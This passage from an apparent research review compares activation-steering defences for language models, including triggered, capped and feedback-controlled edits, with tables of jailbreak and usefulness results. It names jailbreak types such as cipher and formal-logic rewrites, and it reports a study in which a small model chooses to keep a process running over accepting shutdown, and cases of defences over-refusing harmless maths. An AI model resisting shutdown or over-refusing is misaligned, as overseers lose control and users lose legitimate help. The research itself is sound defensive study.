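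The probe is only moderately accurate, classifying 76% to 80% of 600 new comments correctly. DSAS tolerates this partly because an uncertain probe outputs values near 0.5, which amounts to a fixed edit at half strength. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, performance fell towards that of the fixed edit but not below it. This would not protect against a probe that is confidently wrong. Adding the gate to the same steering method slowed text generation by 2% to 6%.

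### Reading a cleaner signal

Luo and colleagues attribute many of CAST's false triggers to the signal it reads. In each layer, two components add their results to the main stream of activations:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention gathers information from earlier tokens. Researchers often interpret the feed-forward component as a store of knowledge, where patterns in the input retrieve associated content. The sum of both outputs and everything earlier layers computed mixes the topic of a request with its style and context. Luo and colleagues reasoned that a harmful request disguised as code or formal logic should still retrieve knowledge about the harmful topic, so the topic should be easier to detect in the feed-forward output alone than in the sum.

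Their method, FFN-Guided Activation Steering (FGAS), averages this output over all the tokens of a query at one layer and compresses the result to 96 numbers. It then compares them with the centres of two groups, 505 harmful queries and 505 harmless ones, and adds a refusal vector if

similarity to the harmful centre − similarity to the harmless centre ≥ threshold.

Luo and colleagues tested FGAS against five jailbreaks, techniques for disguising a harmful request so that a model complies. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attacks that failed, and the second is a usefulness score that averages results on instruction-following, an exam, school mathematics and safe questions that sound dangerous.

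| Defence | Type | Phi4-mini | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.4 / 83.3 | 44.0 / 82.9 | 44.0 / 89.0 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | fixed | 85.0 / 69.9 | 89.6 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 43.1 |
| Surgical | fixed | 86.4 / 66.1 | 75.0 / 77.4 | 62.0 / 84.1 |
| SCANS | triggered | 67.6 / 75.0 | 80.6 / 76.6 | 59.6 / 74.7 |
| CAST | triggered | 97.6 / 74.8 | 98.6 / 60.8 | 92.2 / 85.0 |
| FGAS | triggered | 97.8 / 81.2 | 97.4 / 81.2 | 98.0 / 87.4 |

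On Qwen3-8B, the fixed defences show the problem that Luo and colleagues describe. Surgical kept the model useful but stopped only 62% of attacks, while Jailbreak Antidote stopped 91% but halved the usefulness score. FGAS avoided this trade-off. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed when the researchers raised its strength from 0 to 3. A strength of 0.5 stopped one attack, but stopping another, which rewrites requests as formal logic, took a strength of at least 1.

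CAST stopped about as many attacks as FGAS on two of the three models, so most of FGAS's advantage comes from fewer false triggers. On Gemma, CAST reduced accuracy in school mathematics from 84.7% to 24.7%, while FGAS kept it at 84.3%. In one example, CAST refused to work out how many grams of crisps would fit within a calorie target. SCANS had the opposite problem on Phi4-mini, where it stopped barely more attacks than no defence. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a trigger that misses many harmful inputs.

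When the researchers made FGAS read the main stream instead, it stopped fewer attacks and was less useful, which supports their explanation. They did not test attacks spread over several turns.

Other variants change the edit as well as the trigger. Fereidouni and colleagues gate individual numbers within the activation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes AlphaSteer and several similar methods. AlphaSteer learns an edit designed to leave harmless activations almost unchanged.

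### Checking an edit before keeping it

CAST and FGAS assume that the edit will help once the trigger has fired. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tests each edit first and keeps the smallest one that works. In the test scenarios, a very small model chooses between accepting a shutdown (STOP) and leaving a process running (KEEP). The model only picks an answer, and no real process stops.

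The detector is a set of decision trees that takes features from layers 6, 10 and 18. The steering direction comes from gradients, which show how much a small change to each number in the activation would raise the model's preference for KEEP over STOP. Davaripour averaged these over 24 training scenarios to get a direction v of length 1. If the detector fires and the model prefers KEEP, the system tries

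h′ = h − strength × (length of h) × v

at layer 10, with strengths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn. It accepts the first edit that changes the answer to STOP, lowers the probability of KEEP, and leaves enough probability on the two valid answers. The last check guards against an edit that appears to work only because it has made the model incoherent. If no strength passes, the model's original answer stands.

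Davaripour chose this policy from 160 candidates on training data, then tested it on 192 new scenarios, each with the answers in both orders. The detector found 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios (75% recall). It wrongly fired on 8 of the 96 controls (90% precision), but none of the control answers changed.

But the system also had little benefit. In the detected shutdown scenarios, it had 84 chances to turn KEEP into STOP and succeeded in 2. The overall rate of STOP answers rose from 39.6% to 40.6%. Both successes involved the shutdown of the model itself, and in both cases the model already chose STOP when the answers appeared in the other order. The edit usually failed even when the detector was right, so detection was not the main obstacle here.

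The perfect record on controls is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those tasks have no STOP answer for the system to aim at. The design is still interesting because checking the result can stop a false trigger from changing the output. This check is easy when the reply is a single letter and the benchmark specifies which letter means STOP. For free text, the system would need to generate several candidate replies and have something judge them, which would be much slower and add another source of error.

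### Whether the risk is readable in time

A triggered intervention can prevent harm only if the probe can detect the risky state before the harm occurs. This is a reasonable assumption for a request to write hate speech, because the prompt contains most of the evidence. It is less reasonable for a conversation that drifts over many turns, or for an agent whose mistake develops while it acts, as with the corrupted tool calls in Russinovich's experiments.

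Timing inside the model can also be a problem. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for the best layers at which to detect and to steer three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They judged steering by how much it changed the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
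|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

By the time layer 20 produces a reading, layers 6 to 10 have already processed that token. A system that uses the best layers for both reading and editing must therefore either edit from the next token or process the current one again. CAST mostly avoids this by searching for its condition in the first half of the layers. On Qwen3-8B, FGAS reads layer 16 and edits layer 21. Both systems can act promptly, but they may have to accept a less accurate reading or a less effective edit.

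### One direction to detect and another to correct

The evidence suggests that steering a model along the same direction that the probe reads is often a mistake. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this with hallucination probes on seven models at six steering strengths, and the steering corrected no false answers in any of the 42 combinations.

A probe that detects risky activations well can still give a poor direction for editing them, partly because of geometry. A good probe relies on consistent differences, even small ones. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and risky and harmless activations differ on average by 1 in each. The first coordinate varies widely within each group, while the second hardly varies. The best probe will rely almost entirely on the second coordinate, so an edit along its direction will leave the first nearly unchanged, although the first accounts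 for half of the average difference.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment on three models by building a series of directions that runs from a probe of this kind to the difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but steering along it had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

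Bajwa and Poesio found this pattern for deception and high stakes but not for sycophancy, where steering along a trained probe's direction worked best. Their results also depended on the measure, since edits that changed the model's verdict on a transcript often had little effect on what it wrote.

None of this is an argument against triggered interventions, because a system can use one direction to decide when to act and another to make the edit. CAST, FGAS and Davaripour's system all do this, and DSAS works with any steering method. But a developer has to validate the two parts separately, because a high detection score is weak evidence that the edit will work. Davaripour, for example, had 2 successes in 84 attempts.

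### Which systems measure again

CAST and FGAS determine whether to intervene only once, from the prompt. Neither can detect that the edit has failed, that the trigger was a false positive, or that the conversation has since become harmless.

Davaripour's system measures the effect of each trial edit before accepting one, and it can withdraw an edit that fails its checks. But it does this for a single answer and does no monitoring afterwards.

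DSAS repeats its measurement at every token. Its probes were trained on unedited activations but are applied to edited ones, and this mismatch could be a problem. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version inside the edited model. It performed about as well as the original on two of the three models, which suggests that the mismatch did little harm in their tests.

A probe's repeated readings can still change once steering begins. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model towards fewer redundant checks, and uses a probe to pause the steering when a useful check may be about to start. The probe fired at 12.1% of the points where steering could act, compared with 10% in text generated without steering. The difference is small, but if a developer sets the probe's threshold on unsteered text, the probe may fire at a different rate in use.

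## The case for continuous feedback, and when a feedback loop is stable

A probe's score is continuous, but a trigger reduces it to a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.49 leads to no edit and a score of 0.51 to the full one, so a tiny error in the score can wrongly apply or withhold the entire edit. Continuous feedback can avoid this by adjusting the size of the correction at every token according to the model's state, so that it is zero when nothing is wrong and small when little is wrong. DSAS comes close to this by multiplying its edit by the probe's score. Other methods set a target and correct the model's distance from it.

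The main worry with continuous feedback is instability. Each correction changes the state that the next correction depends on, so a badly tuned loop can push the model back and forth around the target, or further and further from it.

### Activation capping

Activation capping is the simplest method of this kind. Lu and colleagues developed it to stop models drifting away from their usual persona. They first computed a direction v, the Assistant Axis, by taking a model's average activation in its default mode and subtracting its average activation while it played other characters, such as a bard or a ghost. The dot product v · h then measures how Assistant-like an activation h is. Capping sets a floor τ under that amount:

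h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0).

Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the projection v · h is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 4.9, the rule adds only 0.1v, whereas a trigger with a threshold of 5 would apply its edit at full strength.

To set the floor, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 samples of the models acting as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors, and the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

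They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to adopt a persona. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the floor and the layers using these same tests, so the results probably overstate the method's performance a little. They then replayed several long conversations with the cap on. In one of them, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new form of machine sentience, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped model hedged instead and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Because the replays reused the original user messages, they don't show how a real user would have reacted to the calmer replies.

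Capping is less selective than the formula suggests. The floor is close to the average projection of the models' ordinary Assistant replies, so many of these replies presumably fall below it and receive a small edit. The axis also measures distance from a persona, which is only loosely related to harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon give many more harmful answers. Across roles, the correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers in the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52. A cap may therefore also dampen harmless role-play that a user wanted.

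Capping is a closed loop by a strict definition, since later readings reflect earlier edits. But within a single layer the rule can't overshoot, because it edits exactly the quantity it measures and moves it only as far as the floor.

### An edit that is close to zero for harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the whole edit a function of the activation:

h′ = h + strength × Δh.

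The matrix Δ turns an activation h into an edit Δh. Ideally, this edit is zero for a harmless prompt and equals a refusal vector r for a harmful one.

Sheng and colleagues get the first property from a null space. They collect activations from many harmless prompts and look for directions in which those activations have almost no component. A projection matrix keeps only these directions. They then fit the rest of Δ by regularised least squares, so that it maps what remains of a harmful activation after the projection to r.

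Suppose harmless prompts produce activations such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), while a typical harmful prompt produces (4, 2). The second coordinate is always zero for harmless prompts, so the projection keeps only that coordinate, and the fitted edit is half its value times r. The harmless prompts get no edit, the harmful one gets r, and a borderline prompt at (4, 1) gets half of r. In real models, harmless activations have some component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions where it is smallest as if it were zero.

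They tested the method on seven jailbreaks. In each cell below, the first number is the average percentage of attacks that failed, and the second is the average score on four tests of usefulness.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Fixed edit with the same refusal vector | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
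| CAST (triggered) | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of the fixed edit with almost no loss of usefulness. The comparison with CAST is less informative. CAST solved no mathematics problems on any model in these tests, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to its trigger misclassifying the problems as harmful requests. A threshold chosen with some mathematics in the calibration data would surely have done better.

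The null space also means that a harmful prompt whose activation stays within the directions harmless prompts use gets almost no edit, however high the strength. This may be why AlphaSteer's weakest result was on an attack that hides requests in a cipher. On Llama, it stopped 63% of these attacks, while the fixed edit stopped all of them. Sheng and colleagues say the method's effectiveness on reasoning models and larger models is unknown.

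AlphaSteer adjusts its edit according to the model's state, but it has no target to compare the result with. Researchers have borrowed methods from control engineering to make that comparison.

### What "closed-loop" means in PID Steering

The standard industrial controller adds up three terms. The proportional term responds to the current gap between the target and the measured state, the integral term to the sum of past gaps, and the derivative term to how fast the gap is changing. Together they give the controller its name, PID. Nguyen and Vu use the same sum to build steering vectors, with layers in place of moments in time:

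u(k) = Kp × r(k) + Ki × (sum of r over earlier layers) + Kd × (r(k) − r(k−1)).

The steering vector at layer k is u(k), and r(k) is the gap there. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set how strongly each term counts. If the gaps along some direction at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2.5, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third layer's vector has a size of 2.5 + 0.7 − 0.025, or about 3.2. The 0.7 is added because the earlier layers didn't close the gap.

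Nguyen and Vu measure these gaps on training prompts, not while the system talks to a user. They define r(k) as the difference between two averages over those prompts, for example harmless prompts and harmful ones. In the sequential version of the method, they apply the edits for the earlier layers to the training prompts before measuring the gap at the next layer. So there is feedback from layer to layer while the developer computes the vectors. After that the vectors are fixed, and the method adds the same ones to the model's activations for every user and every token.

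Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) make the same point in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, where they call the result "effectively" open-loop. In this report's terms, PID Steering is a fixed intervention that a developer has tuned with feedback. Similarly, a neurologist setting up continuous DBS adjusts the current while watching the patient's hand, then leaves the setting unchanged for months.

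The tuning seems to help. Toxic replies from Gemma 2 2B fell from 4.2% to 0.5% with all three terms and to 0.7% with the proportional term alone. On Llama 3 8B they fell from 5.8% to 0.7% and 1.2%, respectively. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by less than two points on both models. These results are evidence for better fixed vectors, but they provide little evidence about whether to measure anything at runtime.

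### Feedback measured at runtime

Skifstad and colleagues' own method, Activation-LQR, measures the state as the model runs. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a classic technique that chooses corrections by minimising a weighted sum of the distance from the target and the size of the corrections. The regulator also accounts in advance for how later layers may amplify or weaken an edit.

To do so, it needs a simple model of each layer. Skifstad and colleagues approximate layer k by a matrix A that describes how small changes carry through it:

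deviation at the next layer ≈ A × deviation + edit.

Working backwards from the last layer, they compute a gain matrix K for every layer before the model goes into use. At runtime, the edit to the newest token's activation is

edit = (target − v · h) × K v.

Each step adds only the computation of v · h, which is small. The edit shrinks as the activation approaches the target and reverses if the activation passes it, whereas capping leaves activations above the floor unchanged.

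Computing K in advance makes sense only if A stays roughly the same from prompt to prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues scored this similarity from 0 to 1. It reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle ones, even for prompts about the same subject. They also proved a bound on how far the activations can stray from their intended path, and ten test runs stayed within it. The bound depends on a constant that they estimated from samples, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee.

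The comparison included a PID controller that measures the gap at runtime, so the two kinds of PID can be compared directly.

| Toxic replies (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| PID Steering, vectors computed beforehand | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID with the gap measured at runtime | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

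Measuring at runtime made a large difference on Qwen, because the precomputed vectors didn't work there at all, but no difference beyond the noise on two other models. The two controllers also define their targets differently, so measurement may not explain the whole gap. Activation-LQR did best throughout, and its improvement over the runtime PID controller suggests that planning across layers adds a benefit beyond feedback.

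The intervention also degraded Gemma, raising its perplexity from 9.0 to 12.3. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-14B towards truthfulness instead, its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53 to 76, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. An edit that tracks the model's state can still damage the model if the target is too demanding.

For simplicity, the planning covers the layers of a single token and ignores how an edit affects later tokens. Instability is most likely to arise in the slower loop, where an edit affects later tokens through the text.

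### How a loop becomes unstable

A toy example is enough to see the problem. Suppose a model's deviation from its target follows

next deviation = 0.8 × deviation − 0.5 × gain × deviation.

Without correction, 80% of any deviation carries over to the next token. The controller applies an edit equal to the gain times the deviation, and each unit of edit moves the next deviation by 0.5. Each token therefore multiplies the deviation by 0.8 − 0.5 × gain. The deviation dies out if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which holds for every positive gain below 3.6. At a gain of 1.6, the multiplier is 0 and one edit removes the deviation. Between 1.6 and 3.6, every correction overshoots, but by less each time, and above 3.6 the overshoots grow.

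Now suppose that the measurement arrives one token late:

next deviation = 0.8 × deviation − 0.5 × gain × previous deviation.

The behaviour now depends on the two roots of x² − 0.8x + 0.5 × gain = 0. For all but very small gains, these are a complex pair, each with squared magnitude 0.5 × gain. This is below 1 only if the gain is below 2, so a one-token delay removes almost half of the safe range. Each case in the table starts from a deviation of 10, with no deviation before it.

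| Gain and timing | Start | 1 token later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no delay | 10 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3, no delay | 10 | −7.0 | 4.9 | −3.4 | 2.4 | −1.7 |
| 4, no delay | 10 | −12.0 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 | −24.9 |
| 1, one token late | 10 | 8.0 | 1.4 | −2.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| 3, one token late | 10 | 8.0 | −8.6 | −18.9 | −2.2 | 26.6 |

A gain of 3, which is usable without the delay, fails badly once the delay is added. Even with a gain of 1, which previously brought the deviation smoothly to zero, the deviation now overshoots before it settles.

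Delays like this are realistic in language models. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for detecting a behaviour can come after the best layers for steering it. A developer who moves the probe to a later layer to improve detection may therefore have to lower the gain.

A controller that reads one reply and sets the strength for the next has a longer delay. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest user message, and much less on its position in the previous reply. Such a controller would therefore often be correcting a state that the user's next message has already replaced. Because so little carries over between replies, runaway oscillation is less likely, but the old reading is also less useful.

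### Steady-state error

Lowering the gain has a price. Suppose the conversation keeps pushing the model away from its target by 1 unit per token. In the version without delay, the deviation settles where the push and the correction balance:

settled deviation = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5 × gain).

The remaining deviation, which engineers call the steady-state error, is 5 with no control, 1.4 at a gain of 1 and 0.6 at a gain of 3. A purely proportional controller never fully removes it, because with no deviation there would be no edit, and the push would start moving the model again. A higher gain makes the error smaller but brings the loop closer to oscillation.

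An integral term fixes this by adding up past gaps, so the edit keeps growing until the gap is gone. But the accumulated sum remains when the gap closes, so the edit tends to overshoot. Nguyen and Vu observed all of this across the layers of a randomly initialised 150-layer model. With the proportional term alone, the gap levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed the gap after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. In their tests on real models, a high integral gain sometimes made the results worse, particularly when the proportional gain was small, and a small derivative term usually corrected this.

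### A stability condition for a steering gate

Eshraghi and colleagues worked out when their own closed-loop gate is stable, which they believe nobody had done before for a gate that edits some tokens and skips others. They assume that the model's state, which they call alignment, responds as follows:

next alignment = φ × alignment + (1 − φ) × resting level + g × gate + noise.

The gate is 1 if the system edits the token and 0 if it doesn't. Persistence, φ, is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, and g is how far one edit moves it. The gate's probability of editing a token is its base rate plus κp times the current gap to the target plus κi times the running average of recent gaps, in which the newest gap has weight β. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if

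0 ≤ φ − g κp < 1 and 0 ≤ g κi < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g κp) ÷ β.

The left-hand condition keeps the response to the current gap small enough that it never reverses the gap's sign. The other condition limits the response to past gaps, and allows a larger κi when the average covers more text.

In their experiments, κp was 1 and both κi and β were 0.2. With the invented values from the toy example, φ = 0.8 and g = 0.5, the first expression is 0.3 and g κi is 0.1, far below its limit of 11.7, so the gate would be comfortably stable. With these values, the condition excludes any κp above 1.6, although the toy loop remains stable up to 3.6, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. It excludes every setting in which the response to the current gap would overshoot by itself, including those that would settle. Overshoot is still possible when the condition holds, because the response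 to past gaps can carry the model past its target before the loop settles.

To use the condition, a developer has to estimate φ and g for the model in question, and both could change with the subject of the conversation. The proof also assumes that the calculated probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, which may not be true very often. With κp at 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves the probability by 1, so the assumption holds only within a range one standard deviation wide. If alignment varies about as much as it did during calibration, and roughly follows a bell curve, at most 38% of tokens fall in that range. On the others, the gate is either on or off. However, a gate whose strength is fixed can't produce ever larger edits, so the worst it can do is swing between editing every token and editing none.

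Eshraghi and colleagues tested how well the gate chooses tokens, but not the stability condition. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity or towards fear or sadness, and compared gates that each edited the same share of tokens. When that share was small, the closed-loop gate changed behaviour two to three times as much as a gate that picked tokens at random. So did a simpler gate that has no memory and edits the least aligned tokens. On the emotion tasks, editing about half the tokens achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of editing all of them. It also damaged the text less. On Gemma, steering every token away from toxicity raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, while the closed-loop gate at half the tokens raised it only to 23.9.

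They also took the controller apart, again on Gemma with half the tokens edited.

| Gate | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 8.4 |
| Random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current gap only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from reading the current token. Adding memory raised the reduction from 0.21 to 0.24, a gain of 0.03 that is not much more than the variation between runs (about 0.02). At larger budgets, the gate without memory often kept replies at least as helpful. This is good evidence for measuring the state at every token, and weaker evidence for a controller that keeps track of history.

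### Triggers that switch themselves on and off

Ordinary triggers can oscillate too, even when nobody designed a feedback loop. Suppose a probe would read 0.6 at every token without intervention, the threshold is 0.5, and an edit lowers the next reading by 0.3. The first reading is 0.6, so the edit switches on. The second is 0.3, so it switches off, and the third is 0.6 again. The system therefore edits every second token, although the underlying risk never changes. In a log of the probe's scores, the model would appear to keep lapsing and recovering.

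A second, lower threshold for switching off can stop this. If the edit starts when the score rises above 0.5 and ends only when it falls below 0.25, it stays on at the reading of 0.3. When the conversation becomes harmless and the unedited score would be 0.45, the edited reading falls to 0.15 and the edit ends. The next reading, 0.45, is too low to restart it. But the lower threshold has to suit the strength of the edit. A lower threshold of 0.1 would have kept the edit on in the harmless state too, turning the trigger into a fixed intervention.

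Developers can also average several readings or impose a minimum wait between changes. All these remedies steady the system by slowing its response.

### One threshold or two in brain stimulation

Designers of adaptive DBS face the same trade-off, because stimulation lowers the beta power used to control it. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main solutions.

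A single-threshold controller responds when beta power crosses a single level, typically halfway between its baseline and its peak. It works quickly, and in ADAPT-PD, the largest home trial of adaptive DBS so far, this mode targeted bursts of beta activity lasting just over half a second.

A dual-threshold controller has a lower and an upper threshold, typically set 20% and 80% of the way from baseline to peak beta power. If beta power ranges from 10 to 20 units, the dual thresholds would be 12 and 18, whereas a single threshold would be 15. The device raises the current when beta power is above the upper threshold, reduces it when beta power is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In ADAPT-PD the controller updated only every 2.5 to 5 minutes, which is far too slow to respond to individual bursts but fast enough to follow the rise and fall of beta power as each dose of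 the drug levodopa takes effect and wears off.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to | Brief bursts | Slow changes over a medication cycle |
| Speed | Bursts longer than 500 milliseconds | Updates every 2.5 to 5 minutes |
| Possible strength | Sudden events, such as freezing while walking | Gradual fluctuations and involuntary movements |

Koeglsperger and colleagues report similar clinical results for the two modes, but say that clinicians often prefer dual thresholds because they are easier to programme and, with a narrow range of current, behave much like continuous DBS. Slow updates probably also help with artefacts. Heartbeats and movements can look like beta activity and trigger or suppress stimulation, but a brief artefact should matter less to a controller that follows trends over minutes. Other safeguards, such as smoothing, amplitude limits and enforced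 pauses after a change, steady the signal but don't deal adequately with movement.

Whatever its thresholds, a controller has to update faster than the harm can occur. Delay is more dangerous in a language model than in an implant. If an implant responds two minutes late, the patient may be stiff for two minutes. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B took about 60 milliseconds per token, so in 2.5 minutes it would generate 2,500 tokens, more than most replies contain. A controller that slow could follow a persona as it drifts over an hour of conversation, but it could not stop a single reply that explains how to make a weapon.

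### A feedback loop around a robot

The clearest contrast between a strong fixed edit and a closed loop comes from robotics. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes experiments on OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The researchers edited ten neurons associated with motion to make a simulated arm move higher or faster. They either held the neurons at a constant value or let a controller set the value at each step from the arm's actual height or speed. One controller was a PID controller with its output limited to between 0 and 20. The other was a small policy trained separately for each task, with rewards for both steering and finishing the task.

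| Tasks completed (%) | Steering height | Steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Fixed edit at 20 | 27.4 | 1.8 |
| PID controller | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Trained controller | 73.9 | 76.1 |

With the strong fixed edit, the arm lifted a mug too high and hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to put the mug in. The trained controller weakened the edit at that point and completed the task.

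In these tests, the controllers preserved the robot's competence largely by leaving its behaviour alone, so this result is not a decisive win for feedback. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the arm's height was 0.79 metres both with no edit and with either controller, although the target was twice the starting height. Average speed stayed at about 14 centimetres per second, against a target of 30. A fixed edit at 5 instead of 20 also left success at around 71% and the arm's height almost unchanged.

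A smaller test on a different set of tasks is more convincing. The PID controller raised a measure of time spent at height from 39 to 47, about as much as the strong fixed edit did. Task completion rose from 40% to 46% with the controller but fell to 12.5% with the fixed edit. For speed, the PID controller achieved about a quarter of the fixed edit's increase and the trained controller just over half, and neither reduced task completion. Feedback can therefore match the fixed edit's effect without the large drop in task completion, at least for height, but a high completion rate alone is not evidence that it has matched the effect.

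These controllers also had an advantage over controllers for language models, because a simulator reports the arm's exact position. A controller for honesty or distress has to rely on a probe, and feedback drives the probe's score towards the target even when the score is wrong. If a probe for risk always reads 0.2 too low, even a perfectly stable loop will hold the model at a state 0.2 riskier than the developer intended. An integral term can't correct this, because it only removes the gap between the probe's score and the target.

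## Which design keeps more safety and usefulness in language models

A trigger controls when an edit happens without changing what the edit does. At equal strength, a triggered intervention should therefore prevent at most about as much harm as a fixed one, and less whenever its probe misses. It should preserve more usefulness in harmless use, where it can leave the model unedited. If both interventions reduce usefulness equally, the triggered edit can be stronger and may prevent more harm.

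### The same edit with and without a trigger

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the two designs at equal strength. Bosco and Srinivasan worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that uses a running memory instead of attention. They added the same refusal vector either to every reply or only when a probe flagged the prompt, and tried 200 harmful prompts under each of three jailbreaks. Without a defence, 82% to 98% of the attacks succeeded. Both designs cut this to between 5% and 30%, and their figures were identical on each jailbreak, so the probe apparently missed almost nothing. On 100 harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous, however, the model refused 86% with the fixed edit but only 12% with the triggered edit, the same rate as with no defence.

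Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the probe on prompts from the same collection as these harmless ones. On a harder, unfamiliar set, the triggered system refused 46% of harmless prompts. The probe's false-positive rate on that set was 21%, so many of the other refusals would probably have happened without the intervention.

A simpler system that prints a ready-made refusal whenever the same probe fires did about as well as steering. A developer who has a good probe and only wants refusals may therefore not need steering. Steering is more useful where a stock reply won't work, such as keeping a model level-headed with a user in distress. However, most direct comparisons between designs concern refusal or toxicity.

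One exception is *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which reports how often an overseer had to step in during tests on AI agents. Triggered steering removed most of these interventions on a Qwen model, whereas an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions increased them in all three runs. On a Gemma model, a vector for writing style worked better than the vector for the behaviour itself. With either vector, the trigger still kept the edits away from cases that didn't need them.

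### PatchBench and its harmless neighbours

*PatchBench* is a harder test for both designs. It uses 50 harmful requests that each of eight open models had answered, and it tests steering on four of those models. For every request, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the original request, and five reuse its alarming words. A precise repair makes the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the neighbours.

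The fixed edit in the table is a refusal vector that is always on. CAST applies the same vector at the same strength, but only when its condition is met. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused, no edit | 40.1 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| Harmful refused, fixed | 95.6 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| Harmful refused, CAST | 82.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
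| Harmless answered, no edit | 98.6 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| Harmless answered, fixed | 66.8 | 63.2 | 47.8 | 28.4 |
| Harmless answered, CAST | 82.4 | 91.4 | 70.8 | 76.8 |
| MMLU accuracy, no edit | 66.5 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| MMLU accuracy, fixed | 45.7 | 40.4 | 62.1 | 41.2 |
| MMLU accuracy, CAST | 63.1 | 60.8 | 68.2 | 57.9 |

Here the model refused 7 to 29 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts with CAST's trigger than with the fixed edit, but it answered 16 to 48 points more of the harmless neighbours. Compared with no edit, CAST still reduced the share of harmless neighbours answered by 8 to 26 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this loss. On Gemma, CAST lowered the MMLU score by half a point and the share of neighbours answered by 22 points.

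The researchers repeated the test on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters, and the trade-off disappeared. The fixed edit refused 62.5% of harmful prompts and answered 94.5% of the neighbours, against 44.6% and 94.6% for CAST. The trigger therefore lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 18 points and left the answer rate on the neighbours almost unchanged. The chosen strength may have happened to be mild enough to spare harmless prompts. If so, a well-chosen fixed edit compares better with CAST than the results on the smaller models suggest.

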